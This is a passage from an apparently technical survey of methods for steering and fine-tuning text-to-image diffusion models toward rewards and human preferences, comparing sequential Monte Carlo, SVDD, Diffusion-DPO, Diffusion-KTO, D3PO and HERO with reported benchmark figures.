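4. Draw $k$ samples from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Some samples get several copies and others disappear.
5. Continue sampling. The fresh noise makes the copies drift apart. Repeat from step 2 at the next chosen step.

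The strength $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\alpha$ in the alignment target. If the weights along each path multiply to $e^{\lambda r}$ for the finished image, the output distribution approaches this target as $k$ grows.

Suppose four samples for the prompt "three cars on the street" have rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, their weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 7.44. Each draw picks a given failing sample with probability 13% and a given passing sample with probability 37%. Over four draws, a failing sample gets 0.54 copies on average and a passing one gets 1.46. With $\lambda = 10$, the passing weights are about 22,026, so the failing samples almost always disappear and the passing ones average two copies each. Because the draws are random, all four copies come from the same passing sample about one time in eight.

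Sequential Monte Carlo requires more from the judge than best-of-n does. The reward appears in an exponent, as in Adjoint Matching, so the scores must be numbers on a meaningful scale. With $\lambda = 10$, PickScores of 0.22 and 0.23 produce nearly equal weights, and selection has almost no effect. On the other scale in use, the same scores are 22 and 23, and their weights differ by a factor of 22,026. Best-of-n would pick the same winner on either scale.

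The scores must also be informative about partially generated images. ImageReward's scores became reliable only late in sampling, when stopping early saves little compute. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in methods that screen seeds for image editing with a short sampling run, where fewer steps make the results unreliable and more steps take more compute.

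A pass/fail check may meet neither demand. Halfway through sampling, the third car may still be a grey smear that falls below GenEval's confidence cut-off. If all four estimates fail, their weights are equal, and the draw copies and drops samples at random. On average only 2.7 of the four survive, so the four reward queries have only reduced variety. A sampler that skips the draw when the weights are equal avoids this loss, but it then amounts to best-of-four with extra queries. Partial credit for counting would help, provided the detector can find at least some of the cars in a blurry estimate.

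### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman–Kac steering, after the mathematics behind it. It scores samples several times, so multiplying the weights $e^{\lambda r}$ from every check would count the reward repeatedly. One solution is to weight each sample by its improvement since the last check:

$$w_j = e^{\lambda\,(r_j^{\text{now}} - r_j^{\text{before}})}$$

These factors multiply to $e^{\lambda r}$ at the end. A sample that had three cars at both checks gets a weight of 1 at the second, because it already received its copies at the first. Another option uses the highest score a sample has reached so far, with a correction at the final step. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four samples, this option scored 0.616 on GenEval, against 0.578 for the difference rule, but it can make the samples less varied.

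In the main experiment, ImageReward scored four samples at five points: after 20, 40, 60 and 80 of the 100 steps, and at the end. The image with the highest final score was returned, so each returned image required 20 reward queries, compared with four for best-of-four.

| Generator | GenEval, one picture | GenEval, best of 4 (4 queries) | GenEval, Feynman–Kac (20 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
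| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Most of the gain comes from best-of-four. The 16 extra queries in sequential Monte Carlo add only 0.003 to 0.022 to GenEval, though they add more to ImageReward, which rises from 0.737 to 0.898 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both methods run the generator for the same number of steps, so the extra queries add little compute if the reward model is small. If the reward model uses most of the compute, best-of-20 is a fairer comparison because it makes the same number of queries, though it requires five times as much generation. Singhal and colleagues don't report best-of-20 for images.

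In the table, best-of-four reached 52% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it would have reached 91% if every prompt had a 45% pass rate and the judge always found a passing picture. Some prompts probably fail with nearly every seed, and ImageReward doesn't check the same facts as GenEval.

Singhal and colleagues stress that even best-of-four beat fine-tuned models on GenEval, where a DDPO-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.437 and SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO scored 0.581. This comparison is now dated, because Flow-GRPO and its successors train generators to score more than 0.9. Steering and fine-tuning also combine well. Feynman–Kac steering raised the score of the Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL from 0.581 to 0.676.

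Selection was also faster than guidance in these tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance with ImageReward's gradient took 20 seconds per picture and raised the ImageReward score to 0.668, while Feynman–Kac steering took 8.1 seconds and reached 0.898.

Judging takes up a larger share of the compute when the generator makes an image in a single step. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri et al., 2026) replaces the usual multimodal language model with a verifier that reads the generator's hidden layers, which avoids decoding the image and encoding it again. This cut the combined time for generating and judging by 63.3%. However, the verifier needs access to the generator's internals, so the method loses one of the main advantages of selection, which is that it can work without that access.

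### SVDD and sampling demons

Soft value-based decoding (SVDD), which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, follows one sample at a time. At each step it draws $M$ candidates for the next latent, scores their denoised estimates and continues from one of them. The full method chooses at random with exponential weights, but the default setting takes the highest score. With the default setting, SVDD needs only a ranking of the candidates, but that ranking must be based on denoised estimates from intermediate steps rather than finished images.

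In the image experiments, SVDD ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 20 candidates at each of 50 steps, or about 1,000 reward queries per image. Li and colleagues gave best-of-n roughly the same computing time. When the reward was small file size, the median score was −51.1 for SVDD, −71.2 for best-of-n and −101.4 for the original model, where closer to zero is better. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, the median was 6.14 for SVDD and 6.11 for best-of-n, so SVDD's 1,000 queries gave it almost no advantage.

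Li and colleagues criticize sequential Monte Carlo because its guarantees hold mainly for large batches, and because copying across a batch reduces variety. In their aesthetic test, sequential Monte Carlo scored 6.02, below best-of-n. Singhal and colleagues criticize SVDD for reducing variety by always continuing from the single best candidate. Their own version of sequential Monte Carlo beat best-of-n with only four samples. The two groups used different rewards and schedules, so their results don't show which method is better.

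Yeh and colleagues avoid scoring blurry estimates. Their method, which they call Demon after Maxwell's demon in physics, draws $K$ noise vectors $\epsilon_k$ at each step. For each one it takes the step, runs the plain sampler to the end and scores the finished picture. It then blends the noise vectors into one:

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sum_k b_k\,\epsilon_k}{\left\|\sum_k b_k\,\epsilon_k\right\|},\qquad b_k = \tanh\!\left(\frac{r_k - \bar r}{\tau}\right)$$

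Here $\bar r$ is the average score, $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights react to score differences, and $d$ is the number of entries in the latent. The factor $\sqrt d$ scales the blend to the typical length of random noise. Noise that led to a below-average picture gets a negative weight, so the blend moves away from it. The method therefore also uses bad candidates, which SVDD discards.

A partly denoised latent could still become any of several images, so its score is more reliable late in sampling, when less noise remains. The spread of the error in the expected reward grew from 0.08 at low noise to 0.40 near pure noise.

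On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Demon reached an aesthetic score of 6.72 with 16 candidates at each of 16 steps, using 256 reward queries and five minutes on one GPU. Best-of-n levelled off at about 6.5 after more than 800 queries. A faster variant of Demon, which uses a distilled model to finish each candidate in a single step, made 1,024 queries in the same five minutes and scored 7.27. Optimizing the aesthetic score alone did not improve how well images matched the prompt. In another test, the aesthetic score rose from 5.34 to 7.35 while ImageReward stayed at about zero.

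Demon can also work without numerical scores. Yeh and colleagues had vision-language models compare pairs of the 16 pictures, then gave roughly the better half a reward of +1 and the rest −1. This takes up to about 32 comparisons per step. With a pass/fail check, however, if all 16 pictures fail, every $b_k$ is zero and the blend is undefined, so the sampler must use ordinary random noise instead.

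### Search methods that use the reward's gradient

Selection methods draw their candidates from the unmodified generator, so finding rare pictures takes many samples. Several variants instead use the reward's gradient to propose better candidates, and adjust the candidates' weights to correct for the changed proposals. Singhal and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward rose from 0.898 to 1.290, but GenEval rose only from 0.54 to 0.56, and the time per picture increased from 8.1 to 55 seconds. These variants need gradient access, as guidance does, even when their papers describe them as search.

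In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) search for high-reward images, using the reward's gradient to propose candidates when it has one and sampling them without it otherwise. They consider search at generation time too slow for practical use, so they train the generator on the images the search finds. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the trained model scored 8.04 without search, against 7.22 for DRaFT, and its images were more varied.

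Two methods from 2026 appear alongside search methods in comparisons, but both require the reward's gradient. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, object that guidance pushes latents away from those the generator has learned to handle, and that search needs a prohibitive number of samples when good pictures are rare. Their sampler computes the gradient of the denoised estimate's reward and transforms it into a vector $w$ with the statistical properties of random noise. It then mixes $w$ with real noise:

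$$\tilde\epsilon = \sqrt{\rho}\,w + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

The guidance strength $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The sampler uses $\tilde\epsilon$ as its fresh noise, so each step needs one draw instead of many. Hwang and colleagues report that 25 generator calls gave a higher aesthetic score than the best rival method with 500. Counts of generator calls usually leave out backward passes, so computing time may fall by less than 20-fold.

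Direct Trajectory Optimization (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) needs the gradient of the judge and the decoder, but not of the generator. It generates a picture, then treats the starting noise and the generator's prediction at every step as free variables and adjusts them all to raise the reward. Within the sampler, the gradient passes only through simple arithmetic. The method then reruns the sampler and pulls the changed predictions partway back to what the generator would predict, mostly in the early steps. It still needs access to every sampling step, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on open generators.

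On Stable Diffusion 3, ten rounds of this optimization raised HPS v2, the reward it optimized, from 29.71 to 43.78, while best-of-ten reached 32.07. The gap was much smaller on two scores that neither method optimized. ImageReward rose from 1.105 to 1.289 with the optimization and to 1.269 with best-of-ten. VQAScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, rose from 83.94 to 85.36 with the optimization and to 84.96 with best-of-ten. Much of the extra HPS v2 score is therefore probably specific to that scorer.

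## Training on stored comparisons: Diffusion-DPO and related methods

Best-of-n and related methods compute the reward each time a user requests an image, and Flow-GRPO computes it throughout training. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains the generator on stored human comparisons of images, so nobody has to train a reward model, query it or compute its gradient.

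Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Arena as Offline Reward* that a reward model takes substantial resources to train and must also run during alignment. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) write in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* that a reward model may be biased, and that memory limits force methods like DRaFT and AlignProp to update only part of the generator. Lamba and colleagues consider training on comparisons more stable and less computationally demanding than reinforcement learning, because the generator doesn't have to make new pictures as it learns.

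### From recorded choices to a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) began as a method for language models. It combines the alignment target with the formula that turns a gap between two rewards into the probability of a choice. Solving the alignment target for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \alpha\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)} + \alpha\log Z$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every picture of a given prompt. The choice formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. Putting the generator in training, $p_\theta$, in place of the ideal one gives the probability that a person prefers picture $x^w$ to picture $x^l$:

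$$P(x^w \succ x^l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m = \alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^w)} - \alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^l)}$$

Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded choices by minimizing $\log(1+e^{-m})$ over all the pairs. The generator acts as its own reward model, because a picture's reward depends on how much likelier the generator has become to produce it since training began. With $\alpha = 1$, a generator that has doubled the winner's probability and left the loser's unchanged predicts the recorded choice with a probability of two-thirds.

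### Denoising error in place of likelihood

A diffusion model can't easily compute $p_\theta(x)$, because many different paths from noise could end in the same picture. The ordinary training loss offers a way around this. As the proof in *CRAFT* sets out, the log-probability of a picture is at least a constant minus the model's weighted average error in predicting the noise added to it. Diffusion-DPO treats this lower bound as if it were the log-probability itself. For a picture with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, it measures how much the model has improved on the original:

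$$d(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{pre}}(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ are the noise predictions of the original model and the one in training. The loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\kappa\,(d(x^w) - d(x^l))}\big)$$

where $\kappa$ combines $\alpha$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Each update picks a random noise level, adds noise to both pictures and runs both networks on them. That takes four network calls, and only two of them need a backward pass.

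In the sunset record from earlier, the user preferred a glowing picture of two cars to a flat one of three. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 100 and that the original model's error is 0.200 on the winner and 0.150 on the loser. Before training, the two networks are identical, so both values of $d$ are zero, the predicted probability of the user's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.693. The gradient pushes the winner's error down and the loser's error up, each with a weight of 50. The loser's lower starting error has no effect because the loss depends only on changes from the original model's errors.

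Suppose a few updates bring the errors to 0.190 and 0.155. Then $d$ is 0.010 for the winner and −0.005 for the loser, the margin is 1.5, the predicted probability is 82% and the loss is 0.201. Both weights fall to 18, so training puts less weight on pairs that the model already predicts correctly. The updates have also made a picture of two cars more likely for a prompt that asked for three, because the user chose that picture.

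The loss depends only on the gap between the two values of $d$. If the errors had instead risen to 0.205 and 0.170, the loss would also be 0.201, although the model would have become worse at denoising the picture the user preferred. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that in real training runs the gap can widen while the error on the preferred pictures grows, and the generator drifts towards oversaturated or distorted images. The paper adds a safeguard, and in the tests in *Arena as Offline Reward* the safeguarded version raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score to 0.555, compared with 0.102 for plain Diffusion-DPO. The paper on Diffusion-KTO, a related method, says that training directly on preference data avoids reward hacking. This removes the reward model that a generator could exploit, but a generator can still lower the Diffusion-DPO loss while its pictures get worse.

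### What is in the archive

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 usable pairs. Lamba and colleagues report significant improvements in visual appeal and in how well images match the prompt, over SDXL and over a larger version with an extra refinement model.

The Pick-a-Pic app kept the picture a user chose and replaced the other, so one picture can appear in several pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception* (2024) notes that a large share of the images win one pair and lose another. Suppose picture B beat A and then lost to C. At the start of training, one record pushes B's error down with a weight of 50 and the other pushes it up with the same weight, so the two cancel. The paper calls such records contradictory, which seems too harsh because the ranking is consistent, but filtering them out helped. On SDXL,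 the paper's variant of DPO won 54.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO before the filtering and 65.8% after it. Both win rates were measured with PickScore, which was also trained on Pick-a-Pic choices.

The pictures also come from other generators, and how much they help depends on the one in training. *Arena as Offline Reward* compares several ways of using the same archives, scored here by ImageReward on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

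| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.138 | 0.738 |
| Ordinary training on preferred pictures only | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | 0.102 | 0.836 |
| Diffusion-DPO on HPD v3 | 0.509 | 0.841 |

Ordinary training on the preferred pictures helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 far more than Diffusion-DPO did, but made SDXL worse. This is probably because many of the preferred pictures are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually makes, but not better than what SDXL makes. Diffusion-DPO learns from the difference between two pictures, so it can still improve a generator that is better than both. Switching to HPD v3, a newer archive with pictures from a wider range of generators, greatly improved the result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hardly changed it for SDXL.

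### One good or bad label per picture

Diffusion-KTO drops the need for pairs. It needs one picture and a label that says whether the picture is good or bad, such as a like or a dislike. Li and colleagues argue that such labels are abundant online, whereas comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. For each picture, training maximizes

$$U = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(u-u_0)}}$$

where $s$ is +1 for a good picture and −1 for a bad one. The quantity $u$ measures how much likelier the model in training makes a denoising step towards this picture than the original model does. (This step-by-step approximation comes from D3PO, a method built to collect comparisons while it trains.) The reference point $u_0$ is the average of the same quantity over unrelated pictures, or zero if that average is negative.

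Diffusion-KTO's S-shaped curve comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The curve flattens at both ends, so pictures far from the reference point have little influence on training. In Diffusion-DPO, a pair with a margin of −3, where the model strongly disagrees with the recorded choice, gets 95% of the maximum weight. In Diffusion-KTO, a picture equally far on the wrong side gets about 18% of the maximum, which should make the method more tolerant of wrong labels. In a small experiment on two-dimensional points, a model trained with a curve like Diffusion-DPO's avoided the bad points so strongly that it also missed the good ones. A model trained with the S-shaped curve came closer to the good points.

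Li and colleagues didn't have an archive of likes, so they made one from Pick-a-Pic, counting a picture as good if it had won at least one comparison, however many it had lost, and bad otherwise. That gave 237,530 good pictures and 690,538 bad ones. To compensate for the imbalance, they sampled a good picture 80% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can work without the pairing, but it provides little evidence about real likes, which people give for many reasons.

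In Li and colleagues' user study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to the original model's 75% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time. The study collected 300 responses. If those were spread evenly over its three comparisons, the 69% has a margin of error of about nine points. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports that its method beat Diffusion-DPO 56.67% of the time and Diffusion-KTO 66.67% of the time, which would make Diffusion-KTO the weaker of the two. Both of those baselines had extra supervised fine-tuning, so they may not match the versions that Li and colleagues compared, and it is still unclear which method is better.

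### Estimating how much better the winner was

*Arena as Offline Reward* estimates the missing size of each preference from the names of the generators that made the two pictures, which the archives also record. Li and colleagues treat every comparison as a match between two generators and go through the whole archive updating each one's rating, much as chess ratings change after each game. A rating consists of a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. They then treat the quality of a picture as a random draw from its generator's rating. Given that the winner's draw was higher, the expected gap is

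$$Q = \Delta + s\,\frac{\phi(\Delta/s)}{\Phi(\Delta/s)},\qquad \Delta = \mu_w - \mu_l,\quad s = \sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. HunyuanDiT has a rating of 23.41 with an uncertainty of 0.77, and SDXL has 21.55 with 0.78. When a HunyuanDiT picture beats an SDXL picture, the estimated gap is 1.97. When a generator rated 22.97 beats one rated 26.59, the estimate is only 0.32, because the method assumes that an upset was a close call.

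ArenaPO subtracts a small multiple of $Q$ from $d(x^w) - d(x^l)$ in the Diffusion-DPO loss, so the model has to separate the two pictures by more when the estimated gap is large.

The estimate is the same for every pair in which one given generator beat another, so it can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. It may also be wrong in the cases that matter most for following prompts. If a prompt asks for three cars, a user may very strongly prefer a weak generator's plain picture of three to a strong generator's beautiful picture of two, yet the estimate is small.

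ArenaPO did better than Diffusion-DPO in the paper's tests, but most of the improvement doesn't come from the estimated gaps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 prompts, Diffusion-DPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.171. Requiring a fixed gap of 3 for every pair raised this to 0.647, and using the estimated gaps raised it to 0.688. The fixed gap therefore gave 92% of the gain without any information about the size of each preference. The paper's headline 79.0% win rate over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an average over five automatic scorers, with no human judges.

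### A judge that works only once

The labels don't have to come from people. Lamba and colleagues report that a version of Diffusion-DPO trained on AI-generated choices performed about as well as the one trained on human choices. The judge can be a program, a reward model or a vision-language model behind an API, since the method needs only its judgments. These are collected before training starts, and developers can then use them to train as many generators as they like. Labelling all of Pick-a-Pic with a scorer would take 928,068 reward queries, one for each picture.

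A pass/fail reward also works. If 9 of 24 images generated for the prompt "three cars" pass a counting check and 15 fail, pairing each pass with each failure gives 135 labelled pairs from 24 reward queries. If all 24 fail, there are no pairs. In that case, a stored dataset has an advantage over Flow-GRPO because it can include passing images from a stronger generator.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, score pictures once, before training, and don't use pairs. They had a language model rewrite 10,000 prompts in several ways, generated pictures with the model they wanted to align, and scored every picture against its original prompt with HPS v2.1, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor. They kept the group of pictures for a prompt only if a rewritten version had beaten the original on all three scores. They then trained on the 100 best pictures with the ordinary denoising loss,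 weighting each picture by its advantage over its group, as in Flow-GRPO.

The version of SDXL trained with CRAFT scored 1.308 on ImageReward with Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 0.924 for Diffusion-DPO. The claim of "only 100 samples" is a little misleading, because the method first generates and scores tens of thousands of pictures. Even so, *CRAFT* reports a total of 24.1 GPU-hours, including 20.1 for preparing the data, compared with about 638 for Diffusion-DPO.

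In all of these methods, the objective is fixed when the data is labeled, so a developer who has trained on Pick-a-Pic and now wants images with the exact number of objects requested can't get them by adjusting the loss. A detector could relabel the existing images, but only pairs whose prompt specifies a count and whose images differ in that count would help, and there may be few of them. Lamba and colleagues point out that a reward model is more flexible because it can score images for new prompts and be reused over several rounds of training.

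### Counting and composition

GenEval offers a way to check whether stored preferences can replace a reward for counts and positions. Sun and colleagues ran it on models trained with Diffusion-DPO and with CRAFT (scores in percent):

| Model | Overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 42.4 | 36.6 | 3.5 |
| + Diffusion-DPO | 43.3 | 35.0 | 4.8 |
| + CRAFT | 45.8 | 38.1 | 6.8 |
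| SDXL | 55.1 | 42.8 | 11.0 |
| + Diffusion-DPO | 57.2 | 45.6 | 11.0 |
| + CRAFT | 58.0 | 36.9 | 14.5 |

Diffusion-DPO hardly changed the counting scores. The scores are consistent with a test of 320 counting images per model. If that was the test size, Diffusion-DPO raised the number of correct images by nine on SDXL and lowered it by five on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These differences could easily be chance. CRAFT's version of SDXL had the best overall score but the worst counting score.

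Flow-GRPO, by contrast, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's counting from 50% to 95%. Later methods of the same kind need fewer training steps. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reports an overall GenEval score of 0.95 after 1,800 steps, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO after 4,800. But these methods trained on the GenEval reward itself and started from a much better generator. Diffusion-DPO learned from users' choices of the picture they liked, and LRM's developers had found that the winner often wasn't the better match to the prompt. The table therefore shows that general preferences don't teach counting, but not whether stored pairs labelled by a counting program would.

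Liu and colleagues tested that more directly when they trained Flow-GRPO's generator with a DPO loss on the pictures with the highest and lowest reward in each group. The original model made all the pictures in the offline version, while in the online version the current model took over every 40 steps. Online DPO came second to Flow-GRPO on both GenEval and PickScore, and offline DPO scored lower than online DPO. DPO did improve with training, so pairs labelled by a counting program can teach composition. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because Liu and colleagues give only training curves for this comparison and tuned DPO's main setting only for the online version.

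One explanation for the order is that fixed pairs go out of date. For example, if the generator draws two cars when the prompt asks for three, pairs that contrast two cars with three are useful. Once it usually draws three, its remaining mistakes may be cars that merge into each other, which the old pairs may not include. Sun and colleagues write that CRAFT's fixed dataset similarly restricts exploration, that online reinforcement learning may have a higher ceiling, and that they want to regenerate the data during training. But new pictures have no labels, so the judge would have to keep labeling them while the method runs.

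## Human judgment collected while the method runs

When a generator makes new pictures throughout training, someone or something must judge each batch. Most of the methods above use a detector or a reward model, which can score hundreds of pictures in seconds. A person takes hours, but for some goals no program can judge the pictures well.

Yan and Cheng (2026) point out in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* that an optimizer always works on a stand-in for what a person wants, built from prompts, choices or ratings, and that building the stand-in can lose information. McAllister and colleagues write that a person in the training loop could in principle replace the stand-ins altogether.

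Malformed hands are a standard example of a fault that is hard to build a reward model for. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, explain that training one would take a large set of malformed and normal pictures made from the same prompts, and that no reliable model for judging hands existed at the time. A developer would have to collect the human labels anyway, and would then train the generator on a reward model that only approximates them.

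Learned rewards can also conflict with what one user wants. In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) used DDPO with PickScore to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompt "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window". The share of pictures that met the raters' criteria fell from 41% to 38%. They suspect that most people prefer a landscape without a window in the way, so the reward worked against the prompt. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the training didn't help.

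### D3PO: one choice, twenty updates

D3PO, from Yang and colleagues, collects human comparisons as it trains. In each round, the current model makes two pictures per prompt from the same starting noise, which differ because each sampling step adds fresh noise. A person picks the better one or declares a tie, and ties have no effect on training. The choices are used to update the model, which then makes the next round's pictures.

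Applying the DPO loss to a whole sampling path would take more than 100 GB of memory, by Yang and colleagues' estimate. D3PO instead treats every step as a comparison of its own. For step $i$, with $w$ marking the winner's path and $l$ the loser's, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$, where

$$m_i = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(z^w_{i-1}\mid z^w_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^w_{i-1}\mid z^w_i)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(z^l_{i-1}\mid z^l_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^l_{i-1}\mid z^l_i)}\right]$$

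Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1. Because each step is a Gaussian draw, as in DDPO, the logarithms are easy to compute:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(z_{i-1}\mid z_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_{i-1}\mid z_i)} = \frac{\|z_{i-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}(z_i)\|^2 - \|z_{i-1}-\mu_\theta(z_i)\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Training moves the model's mean towards the winner's step and away from the loser's. With 20 sampling steps, one human choice gives 20 updates.

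This assumes that every step of the winning path was better than the matching step of the losing one. Yang and colleagues compare the assumption to game-playing programs that reward every move of a won game. If a picture of three cars beats a picture of two because of one early step, the other 19 steps get the same credit. The researchers saw no better option, because people can easily compare finished pictures but can't tell which of two noisy latents is more promising.

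In the runs with human raters, the model from each round became the reference for the next. The loss therefore discourages large changes within a round, but nothing limits how far the model moves from the original over many rounds.

Yang and colleagues first tested D3PO with a program, rather than people, making the choices. Depending on the run, the program picked the smaller file, the larger file or the picture with the higher LAION aesthetic score. D3PO did nearly as well as DDPO and DPOK, which received the actual scores, so not knowing how much better the chosen picture was made little difference in these tests. Each run used 32,000 pictures.

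Then people made the choices:

- **Hands.** For the prompt "1 hand", the model made seven pictures from each starting noise, and a person tagged the malformed ones. Every untagged picture counted as better than every tagged one, so seven pictures could give up to 12 comparisons. After five rounds of 1,000 pictures, 33.3% of the hands were normal. Hiranaka and colleagues measured 11.9% for the original model.
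- **Safety.** The model made 1,000 pictures in each of ten rounds from suggestive prompts such as "provocative art". One person tagged the unsafe pictures and another checked the tags. Yang and colleagues report that the trained model consistently produced safe pictures.
- **Match to the prompt.** Sixteen people compared two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds, which makes 40,000 comparisons. Five other people then judged pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred D3PO's 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for reward-weighted training, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for ordinary training on the preferred pictures.

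### HERO: from marks to scores

Hiranaka and colleagues argue that thousands of labels per task are too many for one person adapting a generator to their own taste. Their method, HERO, trains on a single prompt. In each round the model makes 64 or 128 pictures, and a person marks the good ones and picks the best one.

HERO then trains a small network $E$, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, that turns each finished latent into a vector. The training loss is zero once the best picture's vector is more similar to the good pictures' vectors than to the bad ones' by a margin of 0.5. The reward for a picture is its similarity to the best one:

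$$R(z_0) = \frac{E(z_0)\cdot E(z_0^{\text{best}})}{\|E(z_0)\|\,\|E(z_0^{\text{best}})\|}$$

DDPO then trains the generator on these rewards. A plain good-or-bad mark gives every good picture the same reward, but these rewards also distinguish the nearly best pictures from the barely acceptable ones. On a prompt for a narcissus by a spring, HERO reached a success rate of 91%, compared with 78% for a version that used the marks directly as rewards of 1 and 0.

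The marks also determine the starting noise for the next round. Half of the new pictures start from the noise of the best picture and half from the noise of the good ones, each with a little fresh noise added. Pictures that start from similar noise tend to have similar layouts, so the next round contains more good pictures.

Each round adds noise with a variance of 0.1, so if the rule works as written, the starting noise gets longer every time. For Stable Diffusion, its length would go from about 128 to 134 in the second round and 167 in the eighth, well outside the range the generator originally learned to handle. Hiranaka and colleagues prove that the noise stays close to normal only when the pictures they build on began from ordinary noise, which is true only in the second round. The results suggest that the generator still works, perhaps because it trains on this noise as it goes.

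Three people each trained their own models with 512 marks per prompt. The table gives average success rates in percent. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a few example pictures, here each rater's four favourites from the first batch.

| Task | Original | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | DDPO on PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
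| Black cat sitting in a box | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

HERO did best on every task, but the mountain task weakens the case for live raters. PickScore failed on it, but a more detailed prompt solved most of the problem without any labels. The rose and cat tasks support the case better, since neither a longer prompt nor DreamBooth got past 50% on them.

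HERO's success rates come from the last round's pictures, which started from the selected noise. Anyone who uses the trained generator has to keep that noise too, and the rates don't measure how well the generator does from ordinary random noise. The people who marked pictures during training also graded the results, which makes sense for personal taste but leaves room for bias.

HERO had a 34.2% success rate at generating normal hands with 1,152 human judgments, about the same as D3PO with 5,000. Hiranaka and colleagues call this four times as efficient. They took D3PO's figure from its paper, so different people decided what counted as a normal hand, and the true ratio could be smaller or larger.

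The models applied what they learned to related prompts. One rater preferred green mountains and another snowy ones, and each rater's model still followed that preference when the prompt changed to a hiker on a hill. In another test, feedback on a single suggestive prompt raised the share of safe pictures on Yang and colleagues' 14 prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%.

HERO only works if the original model sometimes gets the picture right. If 1% of its pictures are good, a first batch of 64 contains no good ones about 53% of the time, and the rater has nothing to mark as good.

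### Live choices with FDFO

FDFO, the finite-difference method of McAllister and colleagues, requires only a judgment of which of two pictures is better, so they also tried it with one of themselves as the judge. That person compared 3,200 pairs of pictures in about four hours, over 50 rounds of generating, choosing and training. The prompts covered many subjects, and the run used neither a reward model nor stored comparisons.

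McAllister and colleagues show pictures that improve over the rounds but give no scores or ratings by anyone else. Their experiment shows that the loop can run in an afternoon, but not how much it improved the generator or whether other people would agree with the choices. They say that four hours would have been far too little for methods like Flow-GRPO, which is plausible because those methods use many more pictures, but they didn't test this with human raters.

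### Comparing instead of scoring

A rater who gives a street scene 6 out of 10 may give a similar one 7 after an hour of rating worse pictures. Comparing two pictures side by side avoids this problem because the rater judges both by the same standard. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, say that people often can't put a number on how far a picture is from the one they have in mind, but can reliably pick the closer of two.

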